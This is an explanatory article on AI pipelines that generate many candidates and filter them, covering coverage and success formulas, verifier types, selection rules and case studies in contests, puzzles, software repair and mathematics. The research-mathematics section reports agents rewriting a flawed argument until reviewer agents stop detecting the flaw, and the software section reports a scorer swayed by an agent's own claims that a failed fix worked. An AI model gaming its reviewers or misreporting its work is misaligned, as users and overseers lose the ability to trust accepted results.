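# AI pipelines that generate many candidates and filter them: structure, design and failure points

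## What are the parts of a generate-and-filter pipeline?

A generate-and-filter pipeline is an AI system that produces several complete outputs for one task, then runs checks to decide which, if any, to return. The task may be to answer a maths question, fix a bug in a program or prove a theorem. The approach works because a language model makes partly random choices as it writes, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers, and one may be right when the other is wrong.

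Generating many candidates and picking one can improve results a lot. In an early demonstration, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each school-maths question and used a second model to pick one. This let a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly outperform a model with 175 billion that answered once. But a person or program has to pick the candidate without an answer key.

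### One question, five candidates

One question in Cobbe and colleagues' set asks how much food a kennel needs for a week if it has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kg a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kg. The dogs eat 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day, so the answer is 147 kg. One model the researchers tested answered 56 because it counted only one dog of each breed. Another answered 49 because it counted only one German Shepherd and used the number of bulldogs, 2, as the kilograms of food they eat a day.

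The generator is the model that produces the outputs. It may be an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools. Each complete output is a candidate, and N is the number of candidates the generator draws. Suppose N = 5 in an invented example that reuses those two real mistakes. Candidates 1 and 5 end in 56, candidate 3 ends in 147, candidate 4 ends in 49, and candidate 2 breaks off before reaching an answer.

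A filter that takes little compute goes first and removes candidate 2, which contains no answer to submit. Filters for code can check more. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes a system that generates extra programs and drops any that fail to compile, fail a public test or duplicate a program it already holds. A candidate that passes these checks is eligible but not necessarily correct.

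The verifier comes next. It is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. If it gives the four remaining candidates scores of 0.62, 0.81, 0.35 and 0.58, and accepts everything above 0.5, candidates 1, 3 and 5 pass. A selector, the rule that turns verdicts, scores or votes into one submitted output, then chooses among them. With a threshold of 0.9, no candidate would have passed and the pipeline would have abstained. Benchmarks usually count abstaining as a failure, though a user might well prefer it to a wrong answer.

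### Coverage

Write p for the chance that one candidate from this generator is correct. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, and N independent candidates are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Many papers call coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, pass@N or pass@k. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2), coverage is 20% with one candidate, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen.

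The formula holds for one question with one value of p, and people often misapply it by using an average over several questions. If one question has p = 0.4 and the generator never solves another, the average is 0.2, and the formula predicts 97% coverage after sixteen tries. The actual coverage is about 50%, because no number of tries helps with the second question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same effect in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, succeeds in 27% of its attempts on a sample of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. With p = 0.27, the formula predicts 96% coverage at ten tries. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

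Measuring coverage from the candidates themselves is safer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) draw a large pool of candidates for each problem, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random sample of k would contain at least one of them. For example, if two candidates in a pool of ten are correct, 70 of the 210 ways to pick four miss both, so the estimated coverage at four tries is two thirds. Averaging these estimates over all the problems gives the benchmark figure.

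Coverage is not the same as accuracy. Computing coverage requires the answer key, which the pipeline doesn't have when it chooses a candidate. Experiments that compare selectors must therefore withhold the key from them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) freezes the pool, removes every benchmark answer and correctness flag, runs all the selectors on the same pool, and restores the labels only after each selector has chosen.

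The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the pool holds a correct candidate, called coverage, multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is one. The second chance can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed coverage with any selector. Tomihari and Ichikawa point out that this limit holds without assuming independence. A better verifier brings accuracy closer to coverage, but raising coverage requires more or better generation.

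In practice, the filter can often miss correct candidates. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers with majority votes and a trained scorer, but the accuracy of the method that gained the most over that range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing accuracy by coverage, that method found a correct answer in about 49% of the problems where one was available at 100 candidates, and in about 42% at 10,000.

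### What a verifier observes

Verifiers differ mostly in what they have access to, and their mistakes follow from that. A verifier's true-acceptance rate, τ, is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. In the kennel pool, the verifier accepted the one correct candidate and two of the three wrong ones, so τ is 1 and f is two thirds for that pool. Whenever f is above zero, some accepted candidates may be wrong. If the pipeline picks at random from the accepted candidates, its accuracy is limited by the share of them that are correct (the precision ceiling), no matter how many candidates the generator draws.

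Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with expected ones, so they check its behaviour only on those inputs. If the kennel task were to write a program that takes the number of dogs of each breed, a program that ignored those numbers and always returned 56 would pass a test with one dog of each breed. Tests also reject some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In 35 of the 122 problems they could check, some of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one, and some tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 11.3% of the problems had test suites that gave different results on repeated runs of the same candidate.

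A proof checker such as Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, tests whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. This is the strictest kind of verifier, but its verdict covers only the statement as written. A checker would confirm both (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 and 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 56, though only the first answers the kennel problem. The pipeline in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) partly guards against this with a tool that checks that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement and restricts which axioms the proof may use. A separate reviewer still has to look for misunderstandings of the problem.

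A reward model is a verifier trained to give an output a numerical score, usually from human preferences or correctness labels. It takes the text of the question and the candidate as input, and scores the candidate using features that tended to go with good labels in training. The labels themselves can miss errors. Cobbe and colleagues marked training solutions as correct whenever the final number was correct, so a solution that reached the right number through two cancelling errors would have been labelled correct.

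A model acting as judge is a general language model instructed to score a candidate or compare two. It receives the same text as a reward model but can write out an analysis before its verdict, perhaps redoing a calculation along the way, which takes much more computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a small scoring model with Heimdall, a model trained to reason about each solution before judging it. Scoring 32 solutions to a competition problem with the small model took about 2% of the computation used to generate them, while one pass of Heimdall over the same 32 took over 50% more computation than generating them.

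All of these can work on finished candidates. Process verifiers, which score unfinished outputs step by step, can also work during generation.

### Six ways to select

With the pool and the scores held fixed, the choice of selector alone decides whether the kennel pipeline gets its question right.

| Selector | Rule | Submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted | The earliest candidate above the threshold | 56 |
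| Random among accepted | Any candidate above the threshold, with equal chance | 147 one time in three, otherwise 56 |
| Highest score | The candidate with the top score | 147 |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | 56, with two votes |
| Score-weighted vote | The answer with the largest total score | 56, with 1.20 against 0.81 |
| Direct comparison | A judge weighs leading candidates against each other | Depends on the judge |

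The first two rules look different in the table only because candidate 1 happened to come first. If the candidates are independent draws from one generator, their order carries no information, so both rules yield a correct answer equally often. Taking the first accepted candidate is more practical because the generator can stop as soon as one passes. Drawing candidates until one passes a threshold, and keeping that one, is called rejection sampling.

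Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates and submits the one with the highest score. Some papers confuse it with rejection sampling. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web, uses "rejection sampling" for best-of-N. The system submitted the highest-scoring of 64 answers, and people preferred these to answers the same model gave without selection 68% of the time. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters when reading results because rejection sampling has a threshold and may submit nothing, while best-of-N always submits an answer, even if every candidate is bad.

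Majority voting needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for sampled reasoning, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school-maths questions from 56.5% to 74.4%. It fails when a mistake is more common than the correct answer, as in the kennel pool. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers. A plain count of votes is useless for programs or essays, because two correct programs or two good essays will hardly ever be identical.

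Tomihari and Ichikawa have the judge compare the top two candidates directly, then again in reverse order, so that a preference for whichever comes first doesn't decide the result.

None of these rules is best on every task. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 candidates per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single candidate was right 51.9% of the time. Submitting the highest-scoring candidate raised accuracy to 60.8%, majority voting to 66.6% and score-weighted voting to 68.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, highest score and majority vote were nearly equal, at 63.9% and 63.5%. The scoring model did relatively better on science, which is a little surprising because it was trained on mathematics.

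### An older design, from search and recommendation

Search engines and recommendation systems used staged filtering before language models did. A company with millions of videos can't run its best ranking model on every one of them each time a user opens the app. *Full Stage Learning to Rank* (2024), by Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the video platform Kuaishou, describes a typical funnel of four stages. Retrieval cuts the whole catalogue to 10,000 items, pre-ranking cuts those to 500, ranking to 50, and re-ranking to the 6 that the user sees. Each stage after the first receives only the items that the previous one kept.

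The stages that use the least compute per item come first because they handle the most items. If ranking takes twenty times as much compute per item as pre-ranking, then ranking 500 items takes as much compute as pre-ranking 10,000. Culpepper, Clarke and Lin (2016), in *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems*, list published sizes for the first pool in web search that range from 20 documents to tens of thousands, so there was no standard size. According to Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, early stages are designed for high recall (the share of relevant items that get through), and later stages for precision (the share of items getting through that are relevant).

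Much of this carries over to generated candidates, with some important exceptions. A catalogue exists before anyone searches it, so a deeper search will find a good video that retrieval missed. But if a generator produces sixteen wrong answers, the pipeline has no others to search and must generate more.

Generating a candidate also takes more compute than fetching one from an index, because each one generated requires a full run of the model, so the first stage can easily use the most compute in the pipeline. A generator can repeat itself, too. In the kennel pool, two of the five candidates made the same mistake, so the pool had less variety than its size suggests, and those two were enough for the mistake to win the vote.

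### Answers and training data

The same pipeline can be used to choose an answer or to choose training data. In the kennel example, it chooses an answer, sending one output to the user and discarding the rest. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining verifiers without labelled examples, notes that many training methods now also use repeated sampling followed by imperfect checking, including for selecting synthetic data (training text that a model wrote).

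In the simplest version, a reward model filters a batch of candidates and the developers train the generator further on the top ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls this rejection sampling, a third meaning of the term. The developers may keep several candidates for one question and none for another. When no candidate is acceptable, they lose a training example, whereas a user would have gone without an answer. If a wrong candidate passes the filter, the next version of the generator is trained to imitate it.

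## How do working systems arrange the stages?

Designers arrange the stages around what they can check and how much work each check takes. A computer can run a contest's example tests on a million programs, but checking a new proof takes a long and careful reading. The four systems described here work on programming contests, visual puzzles, software repairs and research mathematics.

### Programming contests

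In a programming contest, competitors write programs and a server runs them on hidden tests. Each problem comes with an example test or two, each an input with its correct output, and wrong submissions bring a penalty. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that drew up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. To vary the candidates, the researchers had the model write half of them in Python and half in C++, and put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in each prompt.

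The first filter runs every program on the example tests. With the largest model, which has 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% of programs passed, or about 7,300 in a million. For some problems, tens of thousands passed, and for about 8% of problems none did.

A correct program rarely fails this filter, except on problems with several valid outputs. When Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in simulated contests, they changed the example outputs of such problems to the most standard ones. They acknowledge that this gave the system a slight advantage.

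Wrong programs can easily pass the example tests. The largest model found a program that passed them for 92% of the 117 problems in the validation set, but ten submissions per problem, drawn from the passing programs, solved 31.8% of the problems. For some of the unsolved problems, the candidates included a correct program that the system never submitted, and for the rest they included none.

The next stage avoids wasting submissions on programs that do the same thing. A separate model writes new test inputs, and the pipeline runs the remaining programs on them and groups those that produce the same outputs. The correct outputs are unknown, but grouping doesn't require them, and even an invalid input can reveal that two programs behave differently. AlphaCode then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on.

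Clustering is a form of majority voting that works for programs. Li and colleagues suggest that taking the largest clusters first works best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways. Ten submissions also protect against a mistake that many programs share. Suppose that 3,000 programs share one mistake, 900 are correct and the rest form smaller clusters. A single submission chosen by vote would be wrong, but AlphaCode would submit a program with the shared mistake first and a correct program second.

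The table gives the share of validation problems that the largest model solved with ten submissions.

| Programs drawn per problem | Example tests only | Example tests and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Adding clustering to the example tests did as well with 100,000 programs as the tests alone did with a million. The example tests mattered even more. When Li and colleagues picked ten programs at random without filtering, generating more programs made no difference to the solve rate. Even with both stages, accuracy remained far below coverage.

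The contest server makes the final selection by running hidden tests on the ten submissions, so AlphaCode's scores are hard to compare with those of a pipeline that must commit to one answer. In ten simulated contests on the Codeforces platform, AlphaCode placed on average within the top 54.3% of participants and used 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Without the limit of ten, its average placing improved to the top 48.8%, but it used 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

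In OpenAI's entry in the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Rohaninejad said OpenAI built no special software around the experimental model for the contest. eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* reports that both models attempted the problems multiple times.

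The entry solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 wrote those 11 solutions, and that the experimental model solved the hardest problem after GPT-5 struggled with it. That problem took nine submissions, so the server rejected eight programs that the experimental model had chosen. With one submission per problem, the entry would have solved 11, the same as the best human team.

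Rohaninejad's account doesn't give the number of candidates or a score without selection. GPT-5 may have been right on almost every attempt at the 11 problems, in which case selection would have added little. The result therefore shows that the whole system was very strong, but not how much selection contributed.

### Visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses at the answer. The example pairs are a less useful filter than a contest's example tests, because several rules can fit all the pairs and still give different answers for the new grid.

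*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidates per test grid. Eight come from models that receive the grids as text, ten from models that receive them as images, and eleven from models that write a program to carry out the transformation. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29, Gemini 3 produces seven, and Claude Opus 4.5 produces one.

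Each of the three formats solves some test grids that the other two do not. Of the 130 test grids for which the system ran all 29 candidates, 15 were answered correctly in only one format: two in text, six in images and seven in programs. Land gives the example of a puzzle whose rule resembles looking through a magnifying lens. Seven of the ten image candidates solved it, compared with one of the eight text candidates and none of the programs.

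The system first generates eight text and program candidates, and skips the rest of the 29 if those eight agree strongly. In Land's run on the public puzzles, it stopped early on 37 of the 167 test grids and was right on 36 of them. The one wrong answer involved a legend that matched symbols to colours. The legend worked in reverse in the test grid, but the models all applied it as before. Because they agreed, the system never generated any image candidates for that grid.

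GPT-5.2 then judges the candidates in three separate runs. In each run, it reads all the candidates together, including their full reasoning, and picks a first and a second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's guesses. Land had also tried a judge that scored each candidate on whether its reasoning was logical. That judge did badly because a rule can follow logically from the example pairs and still be wrong for the new grid.

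The outcomes on the 167 test grids were as follows.

| What happened | Test grids |
|---|---|
| The pool held a correct candidate and the system submitted it | 127 |
| The pool held a correct candidate but the system submitted others | 17 |
| The pool held no correct candidate, but the judge wrote a correct answer | 1 |
| The pool held no correct candidate and the system failed | 22 |

Coverage was therefore 144 out of 167, or 86%, and the judges found the correct candidate in 88% of those 144 cases. Submitting the two most common grids by majority vote would have solved 120, seven fewer than the judges.

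On one of those seven grids, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and one was right. According to the judge's written analysis, the candidates agreed on the main rule but differed over what to do at the edge of the grid. The judge used its two guesses to cover both possibilities. A vote can't do this because it counts answers regardless of why they differ.

The judges didn't always choose the correct answer when only a minority of candidates had it, though. In another puzzle, water flows downward, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judge dismissed the few that handled them correctly as outliers.

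In the one success without a correct candidate, the judge combined correct parts of several wrong candidates into a new grid. Land's judges may write a new grid as well as choose one from the pool, so they can also act as generators. This allows accuracy to exceed coverage, which can't happen when the selector must submit a candidate from the pool. The judge wrote new grids 17 times across the run, but this solved only one extra test grid.

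The advantage over voting was measured in one run, on puzzles that Land had used to tune the system, so it could be smaller on new ones. The evidence for the system as a whole is better, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it on puzzles that aren't public. It scored 72.9%, the highest on the leaderboard in February 2026, at a cost of $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, so the system gained 20 percentage points for about 20 times the money.

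The public run cost $19.69 per task, with 87% of the spending going to generating candidates and 13% to judging them. Land notes that newly released models had already narrowed the gap to his system without such a pipeline, at much lower cost.

### Software repairs

A coding agent that repairs software reads an issue (a report of a problem), explores the code, and produces a patch (a set of changes to the code). The project usually has regression tests, which check that existing features still work. These tests may not check whether the patch fixes the reported problem, so a selector needs other evidence.

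Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent and had it attempt each issue 26 times. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. Their selector works in the following order:

1. A scoring model reads each patch along with the record of the agent's work, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. The highest-scoring patches form a shortlist.
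2. The pipeline runs the regression tests on the shortlist and keeps the patches with the best result.
3. A second agent writes new tests for the issue, and the pipeline counts how many each remaining patch passes.
4. The pipeline adds the scoring model's probability to that count and submits the patch with the highest total.

Because the probability is never more than 1, it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Suppose patches A and B each pass seven tests, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.81, and patch C passes six, with a probability of 0.95. The totals are 7.62, 7.81 and 6.95, so the pipeline submits B.

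Jain and colleagues make the shortlist before comparing regression results. A patch is kept only if it ties for the best regression result among the patches compared. If all 26 were compared first, the patches kept might all be outside the shortlist, and the pipeline would have nothing to submit.

They also measured what different combinations of checks achieve.

| Selection method | Issues solved |
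|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Regression tests and new tests | 43.7% |
| Scoring model | 42.8% |
| Scoring model and regression tests | 47.4% |
| All three, without a shortlist | 49.8% |
| All three, with a shortlist | 51.0% |
| A perfect selector (coverage) | 64.4% |

The full pipeline gained 16.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and a perfect selector would have gained 30. On 13.4% of the issues, at least one of the 26 patches was correct but the pipeline submitted a wrong one.

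The tests and the scoring model do better together because they fail in different ways. Tests often leave patches tied because, for most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many passed on the unrepaired code, so they hadn't reproduced the problem, and many others failed even on a correct patch. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones, and for a small group of issues these made up as much as 10% of the tests. The shortlist limits the damage because a wrong patch can benefit from such a test only if the scoring model also rated it highly.

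Ties are not a problem for the scoring model, but Jain and colleagues argue that it relies too much on what the agent wrote about its own work. In one case, the model accepted a failed patch for SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Its attention (the weight it gave to different parts of the text) was concentrated on passages where the agent claimed that the fix worked.

The other evidence for this is weaker. The share of issues solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when the scoring model received only the patches, but only to 41.4% when it received everything except the agent's written thoughts. Most of the benefit therefore came from the record of the agent's actions and tool outputs, which is reasonable evidence about a patch.

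Improving the checks can also help more than generating more candidates. In one comparison, the pipeline solved 47.6% of issues with 16 attempts per issue. Five more repair attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost much less.

A better generator can matter more than either. Jain and colleagues list a score of 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using tools. That is well above what their pipeline achieved with 26 attempts, and close to what a perfect selector would have achieved with the patches from those attempts.

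Companies that sell models also use repeated attempts. According to Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, some of the scores Anthropic published when it released Claude 4 in 2025 used parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation spent on several attempts at once. The article describes this as unusual for a model launch. Such scores measure a model together with a method of combining its attempts, whereas someone who sends the model a single request gets only one attempt.

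### Research mathematics

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workspace where a mathematician directs a group of agents built on Gemini models. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user, who must approve a set of goals before work begins. For each goal, the coordinator then starts one or more lines of work, which can run in parallel. Each line of work aims to produce a written report. These reports are the candidates, and their number is not fixed.

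A coding agent can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent has accepted both the code and the answers that the tests expect. A finished report goes to several reviewer agents, which check its logic, its references and any results from code, and it passes only when all of them approve. If they object, the agent in charge revises the report and sends it back to the same reviewers.

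If the agent can't satisfy the reviewers, it reports the problem to the coordinator. The system marks the work as unfinished and shows the report to the user with a warning. The user can also step in earlier, because the coordinator accepts messages while the agents work and asks for help when they get stuck.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby benefited because the system kept rejected work. He asked it about an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of relations that its elements obey. The problem asks whether every finite group has such a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite.

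The system started one line of work to prove this and another to disprove it. The first result was a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as wrong. Because the pipeline had kept the rejected proof, Lackenby could still read it. He found the strategy very clever and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer to the problem is yes.

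One reviewer helped to produce the proof as well as check it, like the judge in Land's system that wrote its own grid. The agent in charge had decided to stop at a partial result and submit that for review. During the discussion, the reviewer noticed a method that could prove the full statement, and the agent switched to it.

Lackenby's success depended on his expertise, and he says the system works best for users who know the area. Zheng and colleagues report that some other mathematicians found it less useful.

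Repeated review can also lead to a false acceptance when an agent can't repair a flaw but keeps rewriting the argument until the reviewers no longer detect it. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but the risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the flaw in each new version, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is the coverage formula again, applied to false acceptances.

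In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the argument gets worse with each revision. Early users learned to recognise this pattern and to trust the work less when they saw it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The system worked without human help, had up to 48 hours per problem and had to give one final answer. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, which was a record in May 2026. The model it is based on, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

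The difference can't all be due to reviewing. The co-mathematician had its own tools and no limit on how much text it could generate, while Epoch AI's standard set-up for testing models has a limit. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of work, the reviews and the tools together, but they describe one combinatorics problem on which the reviews clearly helped. The reviewers found several logical errors in the theoretical part of the solution, similar to errors other models had made on the same problem, and the agents eventually corrected them.

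### Where correct candidates are lost

Wrongly rejecting a candidate does little harm if the pool holds many like it. AlphaCode can discard one correct program and still have hundreds that behave the same way. In a pool of 29 grids or 26 patches, a filter may remove the only correct candidate. The table compares where each system can permanently lose a correct candidate, along with its verifiers and costs.

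| System | Verifiers | Point of irreversible loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Example tests, agreement between programs, then the contest's hidden tests | Mainly when the ten submissions run out | Up to a million programs per problem |
| Land's ARC-AGI-2 system | Agreement among the first eight candidates, then three runs of a judge model | When the system stops early or commits to its two guesses | $19.69 per task on public puzzles, $38.99 on non-public ones |
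| R2E-Gym | A scoring model, regression tests and newly written tests | At the shortlist and at each step after it | 26 repair attempts per issue, plus the runs that write tests |
| AI co-mathematician | Code tests, reviewer agents and the user | When the user ignores a rejected report or, in tests without a user, when the coordinator gives its final answer | About as many model and tool calls as a long software session with an AI assistant |

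## How often will the submitted answer be correct?

In a simple pipeline, four numbers determine how often the submitted answer is correct: the number of candidates N, the chance p that a candidate is correct, the verifier's true-acceptance rate τ, and its false-acceptance rate f. The calculation is easiest when the verifier only accepts or rejects and the selector picks at random among the accepted candidates. Abstaining counts as a failure.

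### The success formula

Suppose p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the generator draws 1,000 candidates. About 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 180 of them. About 800 are wrong, and it accepts 80 of those. Of the 260 accepted candidates, 180 are correct, so a random pick is right 69% of the time. This rate would be the same with a million candidates, because the proportions would not change.

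To write this in general, let a be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, so a = τp. Let s be the chance that a candidate is accepted at all, so s = a + f(1 − p). The share of accepted candidates that are correct is a/s, which is the precision ceiling. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, the selector's pick is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

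success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this by giving every candidate a random arrival time and treating the earliest accepted one as the pick. The same method gives a formula for pools drawn from several generators.

In the example, a = 0.18 and s = 0.26.

| Candidates drawn | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% |

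With one candidate, filtering gives a slightly lower success rate than submitting the candidate unchecked, because the filter rejects one in ten correct candidates and there is no other candidate to submit. With 16 candidates, the success rate is already close to its ceiling, so generating the other 48 uses more compute for almost no improvement.

The effect of false acceptances depends on the size of the pool. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong candidate. With f = 0.001 and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point.

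The formula assumes that the candidates for a task are independent draws, and that the verdict on one doesn't depend on the others. This fails when one candidate influences another, as when an agent revises a rejected report. Iyengar also warns that the formula ignores near-duplicate answers, which may bias its predictions, especially for large pools.

Like the coverage formula, the success formula applies to one task at a time. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, if one question has p = 0.4 and the generator never solves another, their ceilings average 43%. Applying the formula to their average p of 0.2 would incorrectly give 69%.

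A verifier can also be more lenient on some tasks than on others. Iyengar ran the example tests from CodeContests on 80,403 programs. The tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but many on a few. In data from the R2E-Gym software agent, the model that scores patches was more lenient on easy issues. Letting τ and f differ between issues cut the average error of Iyengar's forecasts from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

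### Why the same verifier fails on hard tasks

The precision ceiling is easier to understand as odds. If p = 0.2, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 4. The verifier is nine times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a wrong one, so the odds among accepted candidates are 9 to 4, a precision of 69%. In general, passing the verifier multiplies the odds by τ/f.

Now suppose p = 0.01. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the same verifier improves them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The ceiling is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. With 100 candidates, coverage is 63%, but success is only 8.3%. The verifier is as accurate as before, but the generator now produces 99 wrong candidates for each correct one.

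The table shows the precision ceiling for τ = 0.9.

| Chance that a candidate is correct | Ceiling with f = 0.1 | Ceiling with f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 48% |

On hard tasks, lowering f helps far more than raising τ. When p = 0.01 and f = 0.1, raising τ to 1, so that the verifier accepts every correct candidate, would raise the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting f to 0.01 instead would raise it to 48%.

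The accuracy of majority voting also plateaus. Iyengar finds that it stays near 43% on the MATH candidates Brown and colleagues generated with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while coverage reaches 98%.

In a large pool, the most common answer is almost always the one the generator is most likely to give. When that answer is wrong, drawing more candidates only makes a wrong result more likely.

Much of the gap comes from 44 of the 128 problems, which the model almost never solves. With 10,000 tries each, it still finds a correct answer to at least 42 of them, which adds 33 percentage points to coverage. But a vote has almost no chance of picking those rare correct answers. If one candidate in a thousand were correct, a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would also do badly, with a ceiling below 1%.

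### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak model can match any stronger model if it can draw as many candidates as it likes. The researchers used the models of the time on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which served as the verifier. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests, which the researchers used to check whether the accepted programs were really correct.

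One exercise asks for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other accepted programs failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker a model was, the smaller the share of its accepted programs that were correct. For some models, this share was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. These models can't match that accuracy by drawing more candidates, because even with unlimited attempts their accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted programs that are correct. If the extended tests also miss some bugs, the true limits are lower.

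A weak model with a verifier can still catch up with a strong one, as Cobbe and colleagues' result on school maths shows. This is possible if the weak model's precision ceiling, averaged over the tasks, is higher than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Whether it happens depends on the verifier and on how far apart the models are.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the exercises less well. Iyengar used the same data to calculate f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, and found that it is higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

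These findings seem to conflict, partly because the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that are accepted. A weak model can have a higher rate by the first definition and a lower one by the second because it writes many more wrong programs.

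For example, suppose that Vicuna-7B solved 10% of exercises and GPT-4o solved 85% (invented figures), and that every correct program passed the tests. If each model wrote 1,000 programs, 100 correct and about 14 wrong programs from Vicuna-7B would pass. For GPT-4o, 850 correct and about 47 wrong programs would pass. About 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would therefore be correct, compared with about 95% of GPT-4o's.

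### When wrong answers have a cost

The success formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program. The difference matters most on tasks the generator can't solve, because every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong candidate to pass, as with repeated review.

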